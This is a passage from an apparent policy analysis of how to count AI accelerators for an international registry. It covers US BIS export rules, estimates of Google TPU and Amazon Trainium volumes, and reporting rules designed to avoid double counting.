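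Before BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), US export controls did not stop a data centre in another country from renting chips to a Chinese company, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries, including China. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

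Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, added up across linked data centres. That equals 300 Blackwell GPUs (just over four NVL72 racks) or about 760 H100s. The threshold is nearly 50 times the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a cluster to be registered.

For a designer that exports its own chips, this means asking customers whom they will rent to. If a data centre starts renting to Chinese companies after the sale, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must get a licence. The designer isn't expected to track the chips indefinitely. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

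The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. These reports could be useful because Nvidia's new requirement to use Fleet Intelligence does not cover American cloud companies' overseas chips. But like other sales records, they would need to be combined with location checks like those proposed in the Chip Security Act.

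The last major change affects designers directly. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean trade press, two of the three ways to overcome the foundry rule's presumption are now closed to designers located in, or with an ultimate parent in, one of those five countries or a country of concern such as China or Russia. These designers can no longer rely on the foundry's own checks or a packaging company's transistor count. The aim is to stop Chinese-owned companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces that each fall below the transistor limit. A start-up in Singapore now has to qualify as an approved or authorized designer, or its foundry must treat its advanced chips as controlled.

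This gives BIS more information about who is designing advanced chips, but it may not lead to more production figures, because foundries' quarterly reports don't cover designers once they are approved. After 31 December 2026, a designer can count as authorized only if it has applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. If BIS keeps to this schedule, the reports will eventually cover only companies whose applications are pending. BIS could avoid this by requiring foundries to report the same product, model and quantity fields for approved designers as well.

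## Google's TPU: records divided between Google and Broadcom

BIS's list of approved designers includes both Alphabet and Broadcom, and either could reasonably claim to be the designer of Google's TPU. Google sets the chip's overall architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google.

Each company therefore holds a different part of the record. Broadcom's purchase orders and invoices show how many TPUs were made for it and who bought them first. Google knows which of its data centres the chips went to and which cloud customers rent them. Through 2025 either company could probably have supplied a good total alone, because nearly every TPU passed from Broadcom to Google. But by mid-2026 Broadcom was also delivering TPUs to the AI company Anthropic, and Google had a second design partner.

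Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the number of TPUs shipped. Google's payments for TPUs are part of its capital expenditure, which came to $91–93 billion in 2025 and also covers buildings and Nvidia chips. Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue, but only in dollars and for all customers combined.

### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Epoch AI works backwards from Broadcom's revenue. For Broadcom's 2025 fiscal year, which ended on 2 November 2025, the calculation goes roughly like this:

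1. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was about $20 billion.
2. About 65% of that came from custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs, and the rest from networking. That leaves $13 billion.
3. Google accounted for about 90% of XPU revenue, or roughly $12 billion.
4. The price of each TPU model is its production cost divided by (1 − Broadcom's gross margin).
5. Dividing the $12 billion by the average price gives the number of chips.

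Only the first two steps rest on Broadcom's own statements. Broadcom had two main XPU customers in 2024, Google and Meta, so Epoch AI could estimate Google's share for that year by subtracting Meta's. Meta disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which left $7–7.5 billion for Google.

Epoch AI compared several rough estimates of Google's TPU spending in 2025. Google's capital expenditure rose by about 75% that year, and if TPU spending grew at the same rate, it would have reached $12–13 billion. Financial analysts' models gave $11–13 billion. If Google's share of XPU revenue was 80% rather than 90%, it spent $1.3 billion less, enough to buy about 317,000 TPU v6e chips, the main model that year.

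Epoch AI estimates production cost by adding up the processor die, the memory, TSMC's packaging and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. The total for a v6e is $1,600–1,900. Broadcom's margin is harder to estimate. In early 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall margin, then about 75%, but the bank UBS estimated 55%.

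Epoch AI uses a gross margin range of 50–65%. A v6e that costs $1,750 to make would sell for $3,500 at a 50% margin and $5,000 at 65%, so $12 billion would buy 3.4 million chips at the lower price or 2.4 million at the higher one. Epoch AI's median price is $4,100.

### How the mix of models changes the answer

The v7, which Google also calls Ironwood, is a much larger chip with an estimated price of $12,000. The number of TPUs that $12 billion buys therefore depends mostly on how Google divided the money between the two models.

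| Share of spending on v7 | v6e chips | v7 chips | Total chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 million | 0 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Half | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 2.0 million | 2.5 million |
| All | 0 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

Total computing power changes much less than the number of chips, because a v7 costs about three times as much as a v6e and is about two and a half times as fast. An agreement could therefore tolerate some confusion between these two models if it limited computing power, but not if it limited the number of chips.

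Google's 2025 purchases were close to the case in the first row of the table. Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 2.35 million TPUs between January and 2 November, with the combined computing power of about 2.2 million H100s. The v6e made up 87% of the chips and the v7 only 3%.

Google says little about its mix of TPU models, so Epoch AI infers it from product announcements, industry reports and conversations with experts. TPU production tends to switch quickly from one model to the next, while production of successive Nvidia models overlaps for several quarters. If Epoch AI dated a TPU switch one quarter too late, it could assign hundreds of thousands of chips to the wrong model.

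In January 2026, after feedback from experts, Epoch AI revised its estimates to assume faster switches to new TPU versions and somewhat lower margins for Broadcom. The estimated number of TPUs rose by only about 5%, but their estimated computing power rose by 36%. Much of the change came from assuming that the v6e replaced the older v5e earlier, since a dollar spent on a v6e buys about three times as much computing power.

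That revision is large compared with the 7% error in computing power that Huang's count revealed in the Nvidia model. No similar test is possible for TPUs because Google does not disclose its volumes. Outside estimates of prices also differ. One research firm put the v7 at $8,000, and an analyst put it at $13,000. If spent only on v7s, $12 billion would buy 1.5 million chips at the lower price and about 920,000 at the higher one.

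### Google's holdings compared with other owners'

Epoch AI estimates that TPUs made Google the largest owner of AI computing power at the end of 2025, ahead of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Google ranks last of the four in Omdia's estimates of Nvidia Hopper GPU purchases in 2024: Microsoft bought 485,000, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000 and Google 169,000. Epoch AI estimates that Google also received about 2.2 million TPUs that year, with the computing power of 730,000 H100s. A registry that collected reports only from merchant designers would therefore list Google as a mid-sized customer, even though it owns the most computing power.

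Google's lead may be less clear in practice than it looks when measured in H100-equivalents, a unit Epoch AI considers most accurate for training AI models. Running models for users, called inference, often depends more on memory, and Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2026 that Google was using both its TPUs and its GPUs mainly for inference.

### TPUs outside Google

For years outside companies could use TPUs only by renting them from Google's cloud business, but in 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that Google would sell TPU systems to several outside customers. It said one of them, Anthropic, wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Google and Anthropic confirmed the deal in October.

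Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, a summary of SemiAnalysis's research, says Broadcom would sell about the first 400,000 of those chips directly to Anthropic for about $10 billion. Anthropic would presumably rent the other 600,000 from Google. If so, the chips Broadcom sold would not appear in Google's purchase records, and the rented chips would look like any other TPUs in Google's inventory.

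In the quarter to 2 August 2026, Broadcom delivered v7s "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google", Tan told analysts in remarks quoted in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. He expected shipments to Anthropic to accelerate in the following quarter.

In April 2026 Broadcom disclosed a larger supply agreement than the first. Anthropic would get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, and Broadcom would develop and supply future TPUs for Google through 2031. Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027* notes that how much of this capacity Anthropic can use depends on its commercial performance, so the 3.5 gigawatts does not yet correspond to a number of chips that anyone must deliver.

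The 3.5-gigawatt figure is also hard to convert into chips. At the v7's rated power of 960 watts, it would supply about 3.6 million TPUs if it covers only the chips, or 1.8 million if it covers whole data centres that draw twice as much power as their chips. Later models will have different power ratings. The capacity will again come partly through Google Cloud and partly through Broadcom, which will supply what Particle.news calls "Anthropic‑managed servers". That phrase identifies the operator but not who will own the chips.

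In July 2026, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said Google had also delivered TPUs "to customer data centers for the first time in Q2". *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) points out that Ashkenazi did not name the customers or describe the terms, so the buyers could be companies, governments or other cloud providers. Alphabet had recorded only a small amount of revenue from these orders and expected more in 2027. Google still keeps most of its TPUs to use itself or rent out.

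Meta may be one of the buyers. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 that TPUs were running AI models in production at Meta (*Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). An inspector could use a news report like this to decide where to look, but it doesn't establish how many chips Meta has, or whether it bought or rented them.

Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google but planned to revisit that rule once Broadcom sold to outside customers. The 400,000 TPU v7s for Anthropic alone are equivalent to about 930,000 H100s, so keeping the rule would now attribute a great deal of computing power to the wrong owner.

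### More design partners

Google, which used to rely on Broadcom alone, has divided its eighth TPU generation between Broadcom, which supplies the 8i, and the Taiwanese company MediaTek, which is working on the 8t. Tan said in September 2026 that Broadcom was shipping its chip first even though MediaTek had started earlier. He was talking about a competitor, but he had little reason to make up MediaTek's chip.

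Google's list of TPU suppliers is likely to grow. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026) reports that Google is adding suppliers for its tenth generation, and that the industry is debating how this will affect Broadcom's and MediaTek's orders. In August 2026 Google also agreed with Marvell to jointly design custom chips for its TPU systems, in a deal that includes a stock warrant worth up to $12.2 billion. *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) adds that Google is reportedly working with AMD on designs combining a CPU and a TPU. AMD and Google might both report such a chip, or each might leave it to the other.

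An inspector who wanted a complete count of TPUs from design partners would first need a full list of those partners, which Google is best placed to provide. The same problem arises with server makers and resellers, but with TPUs it would arise before the first sale.

### The revenue method in 2026

Outside sales and new partners also make it harder to estimate TPU shipments from Broadcom's revenue. The price Broadcom charges Google no longer applies to every chip. If Anthropic paid $10 billion for 400,000 v7s, it paid $25,000 each, about twice the $12,000 that Epoch AI estimates Google pays. The most likely reason is that Broadcom was selling complete racks, which included networking and other equipment. Dividing the $10 billion by $12,000 would give about 830,000 chips instead of 400,000.

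24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026) puts Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue in the quarter to 2 August at $16.7 billion. XPUs made up 73% of that, or about $12.2 billion, as much as Google spent on TPUs in all of fiscal 2025. But this revenue now includes sales of OpenAI's first custom chip.

In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates for Epoch AI that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up about 65% from the second. At $12,000 each, they would account for $9.6 billion, or 79% of Broadcom's XPU revenue if the shipment estimate and the revenue figure cover the same three months. That is close to HSBC's forecast that Google would make up 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026.

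These figures may agree partly by chance. Suppose Broadcom sold 200,000 of the 800,000 chips to Anthropic at $25,000 each and counted the full price as XPU revenue. TPUs would then account for the entire $12.2 billion, leaving no revenue from the chips Broadcom shipped to OpenAI. Either Anthropic's share was smaller, Broadcom counts part of a rack's price elsewhere, or the estimated prices are too high. Broadcom's invoices would show which explanation is correct.

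The same estimate is a good reason to ask for model numbers. Epoch AI's earlier figures put TPU shipments in July to September 2025 at about 780,000 chips, nearly the same as a year later, but their total computing power was only about 800,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 2 million in 2026.

Forecasts of TPU production cannot replace a count of the chips. Peddie notes in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that forecasts for 2026 rose from about 2 million to about 4 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that Broadcom shipped a total of about 1.3 million in the second and third quarters. Reaching 4 million would require another 2.7 million in the first and fourth quarters. That looks unlikely even if MediaTek's chips arrive in time, though some chips made in 2026 will ship later. For 2027, Peddie's figure is 5 million TPUs, while Particle.news cites a UBS forecast of about 7 million.

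Chips from MediaTek would not appear in Broadcom's revenue. As Google moves orders to other partners, an estimate based on Broadcom's figures could miss a larger share of TPUs, even if it became more accurate for the chips Broadcom supplies.

### One batch in three sets of books

A small example shows how a reporting rule can go wrong even if every company tells the truth. Suppose TSMC makes 100,000 TPUs to Broadcom's order, and the following happens:

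- Broadcom sells 60,000 to Google and 40,000 directly to an outside buyer.
- Google keeps 50,000 of its chips and sells the other 10,000 to the same buyer, for use in the buyer's data centre.
- The buyer also rents 20,000 of the 50,000 that Google kept.

Google and the buyer then own 50,000 chips each. The buyer uses 70,000. The total that reaches a registry depends on what the rule asks for:

| Rule | Broadcom reports | Google reports | Buyer reports | Total |
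|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers report every chip they designed | 100,000 | 100,000 | – | 200,000 |
| Companies report every chip they bought, sold or used | 100,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 230,000 |
| In-house designers report the chips they bought | – | 60,000 | – | 60,000 |
| The company that ordered production reports the finished chips | 100,000 | – | – | 100,000 |
| Owners report the chips they hold | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

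The first rule double counts because both Google and Broadcom designed the chip. It could also produce a total of zero if each company assumed that the other was "the designer". Under the second rule, the registry would count a chip three times if Broadcom sold it to Google and Google rented it out. The third rule would have worked well in 2024, when Google bought nearly every TPU, but here it omits the 40,000 that Broadcom sold directly.

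The last two rules both give the correct total, and a registry needs both. The company that places the foundry order should report each finished chip once, with its model, serial number and first buyer. Each owner should separately report the chips it holds and where they are. The registry should compare the two totals, not add them. Rented chips are already in the owner's total, so they should go in a separate field that names the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also distinguishes a chip's owner from its user. Its estimate of what Google's own AI lab can use excludes TPUs that Anthropic rents from Google.

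Google could instead report all production of its designs, which would cover every design partner in a single report. Epoch AI similarly assigns the components in TPUs to Google rather than Broadcom. But Google would have to get the figures from its partners, including those for chips it never bought, so its total would be more useful as a check on the partners' own totals.

Such a check would be valuable if a partner didn't report. Suppose MediaTek orders another 30,000 TPUs for Google but doesn't have to report them because the rule binds only American companies. Broadcom would still report 100,000, which wouldn't reveal the gap. But the owners' reports would now total 130,000, because Google would hold 80,000, and the serial numbers would show which chips had no production record. If MediaTek's chips went to a buyer that also didn't report, the registry would need Google's own total or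 TSMC's packaging records to find them.

If investors buy the racks and lease them to an AI company, the registry could accept a report from the operator on the owner's behalf, as long as only one of them submits it.

Timing can also cause chips to be left out. If Broadcom records the sale of 5,000 TPUs on 29 December and the buyer adds them to its inventory on 4 January, neither would list them on 31 December, and the owners' total would be 95,000. The simplest solution is to keep each chip on the seller's list until the buyer confirms its serial number.

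*Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) quotes Tan's worry that customers may not put chips to use promptly after Broadcom ships them. Owners should therefore also report which of their chips are installed.

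## Amazon's Trainium: how one company statement corrected an outside estimate

Amazon has published a count of its Trainium chips that can be used to check outside estimates, which Google has never done for its TPUs. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2s, Amazon's main accelerator of 2025. On 5 February, Amazon told investors that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, a far larger error than the 15% for Nvidia's Blackwells. The extra 1.1 million chips would have had the computing power of about 740,000 H100s.

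Epoch AI is less confident in its Trainium figures than in those for any other designer, and Amazon's accounts are little help in checking them. Amazon includes Trainium spending in its purchases of property and equipment, which totaled $131.8 billion in 2025 (Amazon, 2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, so 1.1 million of them would cost $4.4 billion. That is about 3% of the total, too small a share for anyone to tell from the accounts whether those chips existed.

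### Estimating from two data centres

Epoch AI based its Trainium2 estimate mainly on two large sites, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Both belong to Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres used by Anthropic. Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's remarks to estimate how many chips were running at each site, then scaled up the total to allow for chips elsewhere.

| Input, end of 2025 | Central value | 90% range |
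|---|---|---|
| Trainium2s at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Trainium2s at Madison | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | – | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | – | 60–90% |
| **Result: all Trainium2s** | 1.9 million | 1.3–2.7 million |

These are the inputs to a later version of the model. Epoch AI published that version after Amazon's statement, so its smaller error is not an independent test of the method.

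The calculation divides the number of chips at the two sites by the product of the two shares. With the midpoint of each range, the result is 1,034,000 ÷ (0.775 × 0.75), or about 1.8 million chips, which is close to what Epoch AI gets by simulating the full ranges.

The New Carlisle figure has the best support. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 chips there by October 2025 and planned 1 million by the end of the year. Amazon has not confirmed that Madison uses Trainium2. Satellite images can show how much of a data centre is finished, but not which chips are inside.

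The evidence for the shares is weaker. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic's Trainium capacity in early 2025, mostly before the two sites opened, was about 15% of its fourth-quarter level. That suggests the sites held at most 85% of Anthropic's chips. SemiAnalysis also described Anthropic as the only large outside user of Trainium2, with needs well above Amazon's own. Amazon's revenue from renting out Trainium2s grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, as the sites were expanding. Epoch AI still calls its 60–90% range for Anthropic's share a "rough guess".

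The estimated total depends heavily on that guess. If the two sites held 1,034,000 chips, the total is 1.35 million with both shares at the top of their ranges and 2.46 million with both at the bottom. The January figure of 2.5 million implies that the two sites held only 41% of all Trainium2s, while Amazon's 1.4 million implies 74%, if Epoch AI counted the sites correctly.

Amazon's statement may not have corrected the outside estimate. After the statement, Epoch AI spread the 1.4 million chips over time and put deliveries at about 300,000 in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025. The total of 750,000 by mid-2025 is exactly the number Epoch AI thought were already at the two sites. That would have left none for the rest of Amazon's cloud, although Anthropic was apparently using Trainium chips before most of the two sites' capacity came online. Either Amazon received its chips earlier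 than this timeline assumes, or the sites held fewer than Epoch AI thought.

In its February release, Amazon also reported "500,000+" Trainium2s for Project Rainier, about half of Epoch AI's total for the two sites. Amazon may have been repeating an old minimum or counting only New Carlisle. But if 500,000 was close to the true number, the middle values of the two shares would give a total of only 860,000. Both the site counts and the shares would then have been too high, and the two errors would have partly cancelled out.

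An older forecast based on packaging was much more accurate. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024. Together that makes 1.375 million, within 2% of Amazon's figure. The match could be partly luck, since the forecast was nearly a year old by January 2026 and chips are packaged some time before they are delivered. Still, it fits the view that the packaging plant is the best place to count new accelerators.

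### What the statement leaves open

Amazon wrote in its release that "Trainium2 is fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". On the call with analysts, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. Epoch AI reads the 1.4 million figure as a minimum, but thinks Amazon would have said 1.5 million if it had reached that number.

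"Landed" could mean that the chips had been delivered or that they were running. "Fully subscribed" means customers had taken all the capacity, which suggests the chips were running. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 highlights accelerating AWS infrastructure spending* described the chips as "deployed" but gave no new evidence for that reading. In December 2026, Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that servers with the future Trainium4 would "start landing in production" in the second half of 2027 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). His statement leaves the meaning unclear, because landing may mean going into production, or he may have added "in production" because landing alone means less.

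The figure's date is also unclear. It appeared among the release's business highlights, separate from the financial statements for the quarter that ended on 31 December, so it was probably current on 5 February. Epoch AI's timeline shows Amazon receiving about 650,000 Trainium2s in the second half of 2025, or 3,500 a day. At that pace, the 36 days between the two dates would add about 127,000 chips, or 9% of the total.

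These two uncertainties would change the estimate in opposite directions. If Amazon counted only running chips, it had received more than 1.4 million by February. If it counted chips up to February, it had fewer than 1.4 million at the end of December. Epoch AI therefore kept 1.4 million as its estimate for the end of 2025, with an error of perhaps 10% either way, or a range of about 1.26 million to 1.54 million. The data-centre model gave a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

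The statement covers only one model. The Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, and Morgan Stanley had forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 that year. Epoch AI left the Trainium3 out for lack of evidence, so its Amazon total may be too low. Amazon also has between 200,000 and 1 million older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips from 2024. The high figure comes from subtracting the Trainium2s from Omdia's estimate of 1.3 million Amazon accelerators for that year. Each older chip has only about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power, so even a million of them would supply less than a fifth of the combined total. The uncertainty about how many there are would matter much more if an agreement limited the number of chips rather than their computing power.

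Amazon had little reason to understate the number to investors, who like to see a product in demand, but an agreement that limited how many accelerators it could own would give it a reason.

### Why a Trainium leaves no sale

Trainium chips go from Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design arm, to Amazon's own data centres. Because both belong to Amazon, its consolidated accounts leave out any charge for the transfer. If a chip goes to Indiana, there is no US export filing. Customs papers should exist for its journey from Asia, but they may list it only as part of a computer. A shipment from the United States to an Amazon data centre abroad can require an export filing, since US rules cover transfers within a company, but the recipient on the form would be Amazon.

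The last ordinary invoice is therefore the one Amazon receives from TSMC or a design partner. Trainium is reportedly much less lucrative for Amazon's partners, Marvell and Alchip, than the TPU is for Broadcom, so their revenue is a poor basis for counting chips. For example, a design firm paid a fee for engineering work would report about the same revenue from the project whether Amazon ordered half a million chips or a million. A reporting rule would have to establish which company placed the production order for each Trainium model, to avoid the kind of double counting that could arise between Google and Broadcom.

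Amazon's internal records may be improving. Xie, Ahmad and Chu write in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (2026) that a reorganisation in December 2025 put Annapurna in a unit separate from AWS, with its own profit and loss account. To calculate the unit's profit, Amazon presumably records how many chips go to AWS and at what internal price. Inspectors could ask to see the quantities.

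Amazon's internal chip prices would be of little use, because Amazon can set them as it likes. Jassy said in 2026 that the chip business would probably bring in $50 billion a year if it sold its chips, including to AWS, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). Amazon could raise or lower that figure by changing its internal price, even if it made the same number of chips.

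### Which event to report

Since there is no sale, a rule for Amazon needs some other event that triggers a report. The main candidates would produce different counts:

| Event | Evidence | What the count would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon takes ownership of the packaged chip | Supplier's invoice, serial number, packaging plant's output log | Where the chip goes next |
| Staff install the chip in a data centre | Rack inventory, equipment database, inspection | Chips in storage or at a server maker |
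| The chip first runs in a declared data centre | Electronic log, signed with the chip's own key if it has one | Chips in storage, and chips running somewhere undeclared |

It is probably best to count chips toward the total when Amazon takes ownership of them. This happens soon after packaging, so inspectors can compare Amazon's number with the packaging plant's, and the total would include every chip Amazon could later use. The rule should refer to ownership rather than arrival at an Amazon building, because a packaged chip normally goes to a contract manufacturer first and may not reach Amazon until it is inside a server.

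Suppose Amazon takes ownership of 100,000 Trainium3s in March, installs 60,000 of them in June and keeps the rest in a warehouse. A rule that counted chips at installation would record none until June and would never record the other 40,000. Amazon could later move those to a secret site without contradicting any entry. A rule that counted chips when Amazon took ownership would record all 100,000 in March, and inspectors could ask in June to see the 40,000 that had not been installed.

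First power-on is still useful as a second event. It can show that a particular chip works and is where Amazon says it is, and software could report it automatically. The rule would have to exclude factory tests, which also run chips briefly before delivery. Amazon would also need to subtract failed and scrapped chips, some of which may be among the 1.4 million that "landed".

### Anthropic and other users

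Anthropic uses the Rainier chips to train its Claude models but doesn't own them. If its share of all Trainium2s is between 60% and 90%, as Epoch AI assumes, it had access to 840,000 to 1.26 million of Amazon's 1.4 million. A registry that listed chips only by owner would list none of these under Anthropic.

Anthropic could report how much capacity it rents, which inspectors could use to check Amazon's figures. But a cloud customer normally rents a type of machine and doesn't need the serial numbers. Amazon has both the serial numbers and the rental contracts, so it is best placed to link a chip to its main user.

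Some chips have no main user. Amazon says Trainium2 handles most of the work on Bedrock, a service through which more than 100,000 companies run AI models, and one chip might serve many of them in a day. An agreement could require names only for customers that rent a large amount of computing power, such as the 12 million TPP in BIS's remote-access rule, which equals about 1,100 Trainium2s.

### Amazon's 2026 figures

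Amazon has since given investors several more figures for its chips, mostly in money or power, but outsiders cannot work out from any of them how many Trainiums exist. In February, it put the annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of Trainium and Graviton at more than $10 billion. That figure covers more than accelerators, because Graviton is Amazon's general-purpose processor. By July, Amazon (2026) reported a run rate above $25 billion for its chip business and said that Anthropic and OpenAI had made "multi-gigawatt" commitments to Trainium. In October, Jassy said revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton had grown more than twentyfold in a year, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

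Jassy also said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year. At that rate, Amazon would take less than eight months to install as many accelerators as its February count of Trainium2s.

Jassy's figure is clearer than the February one because he named the event being counted, but he didn't specify which chips he meant. If his rate includes the 2 million Nvidia GPUs that AWS plans to deploy over two years, about 1.25 million of the accelerators installed each year would be other chips, presumably mostly Trainium. That number would be 1.75 million if the 2 million counts dies. Amazon could remove this uncertainty by giving the rate for each model.

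A new variant, the Trainium3SR, may also complicate the definition of an AI chip. Xie and colleagues describe the chip, announced around the start of December 2026, as based on SRAM, a fast type of memory on the processor die. If it has little or no high-bandwidth memory, inspectors could miss it when they identify AI chips by that memory or check totals against memory makers' invoices.

### Trainium in other companies' data centres

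Amazon plans to start selling Trainium in late 2027. Peter DeSantis, who runs its chip business, confirmed in June 2026 that it was in talks with possible buyers. He would not name them but pointed to growing demand outside the United States for locally controlled computing (ServerNews, *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД*, 2026). In July, Jassy raised the idea on an earnings call for the first time (Chen, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, 2026), and he confirmed it in October. TechSpot reports that the first products will be complete systems for customers' own data centres, and that Amazon's engineers are already testing Trainium in data centres that AWS didn't build.

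These sales will create the invoices and, for foreign buyers, the export filings that Trainium has lacked. The convenient assumption that Amazon owns every Trainium will no longer hold. The sales may not increase the total number of chips by much at first. DeSantis expects the main difficulty to be getting enough supply from TSMC, so each chip Amazon sells may leave one fewer for its own data centres.

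The location of Amazon's chips is already less certain than their ownership. In its February release, Amazon listed a new service called AI Factories, which sets up AI systems in customers' existing data centres. Amazon could still own the chips in those systems, so its report would need the address of every site, including customers' data centres.

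## Microsoft, Meta and the growing number of custom chip programs

Microsoft and Meta have disclosed less about their own accelerators than Amazon has. Microsoft publishes the specifications of its Maia chips but not how many it has, and Meta has given only a very rough number for its MTIA chips. Epoch AI's sales database, the basis for most of the outside estimates so far, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not Microsoft or Meta. Epoch AI says it may add other designers as they increase production or more data becomes available.

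The omission mattered little while the two programs were small. But both companies now plan to install gigawatts of their own chips, and several AI developers and start-ups are designing accelerators too.

### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its second-generation chip, the Maia 200, in January 2026. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200* (2026), TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometre process, and it has 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and performs just over 5 petaflops at 8-bit precision. That is about 2.5 times the speed of an H100 and almost the same as a Blackwell, and it gives the chip a TPP of just over 40,000. Any agreement that covered Blackwells because of their speed would also cover Maia 200s.

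Microsoft also disclosed that it had installed the first chips in data centres near Des Moines, Iowa, and planned to install the next near Phoenix, Arizona, but it gave no number for either place. The closest figure is a maximum cluster size of 6,144 accelerators, or about 15,500 H100-equivalents, but this is only a limit on how many chips the network can link. Microsoft could have installed part of one cluster or several whole ones.

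Microsoft named TSMC as the manufacturer but did not name a design partner, so an inspector would have to ask which company places the production orders, as with Amazon's Trainium.

Microsoft describes Maia 200 as a chip for inference, but says the team developing its own advanced models will also use it to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Both involve running a model many times to improve a later one. An agreement that covered only training chips might therefore mistakenly exempt Maia 200.

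The next chip, Maia 300, is a much larger project. Microsoft said in October 2026 that it might deploy more than a million in 2027, according to *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Express Tribune. The company also spoke of "multi-gigawatt deployments" starting that year.

These two statements are roughly consistent. A Maia 300 rack holds 96 chips and uses about 167 kilowatts, or 1.74 kilowatts per chip. A gigawatt would power about 6,000 racks with 575,000 chips, and a million chips would need 1.74 gigawatts. If Microsoft's gigawatt figures also include cooling and other equipment outside the racks, each gigawatt would power fewer chips.

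If a Maia 300 were only as fast as a Maia 200, a million of them would equal about 2.5 million H100s. That is about 2.7 times the computing power of the 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon reported in February 2026. Microsoft claims that the Maia 300 does about 40% more useful computing per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", but it did not name those systems, so the claim can't be used to calculate the chip's speed.

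A registry shouldn't count the million chips yet, because they are still a plan and Microsoft said "potentially". The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) reports that Maia will become the main hardware for running AI across Microsoft's products from 2027. But in October 2026, Nvidia's GPUs still handled most of Microsoft's inference, according to Sina Finance.

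### Meta's MTIA

Meta first presented its Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) chip in 2023. According to the technology news site Techzine, it has since put "hundreds of thousands" into use, which could mean 200,000 or 900,000.

Meta's payments to Broadcom, its design partner, provide a weak check on how many MTIA chips it buys. Meta disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. If all of that went on MTIA chips at $4,100 each, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a TPU v6e, Meta bought about 240,000 that year. Both assumptions are doubtful, since some of the money may have paid for design work or networking, and MTIA chips may cost much less than TPUs.

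The number of chips is also a poor measure of their computing power. Meta plans to deploy four new generations, MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500, by the end of 2027. When it announced them in March 2026, MTIA 400 had finished laboratory testing, and mass deployment of MTIA 450 was due in early 2027. Techzine reports that computing speed will increase 25-fold from MTIA 300 to MTIA 500. At that ratio, 100,000 MTIA 500 chips would have as much computing power as 2.5 million MTIA 300 chips.

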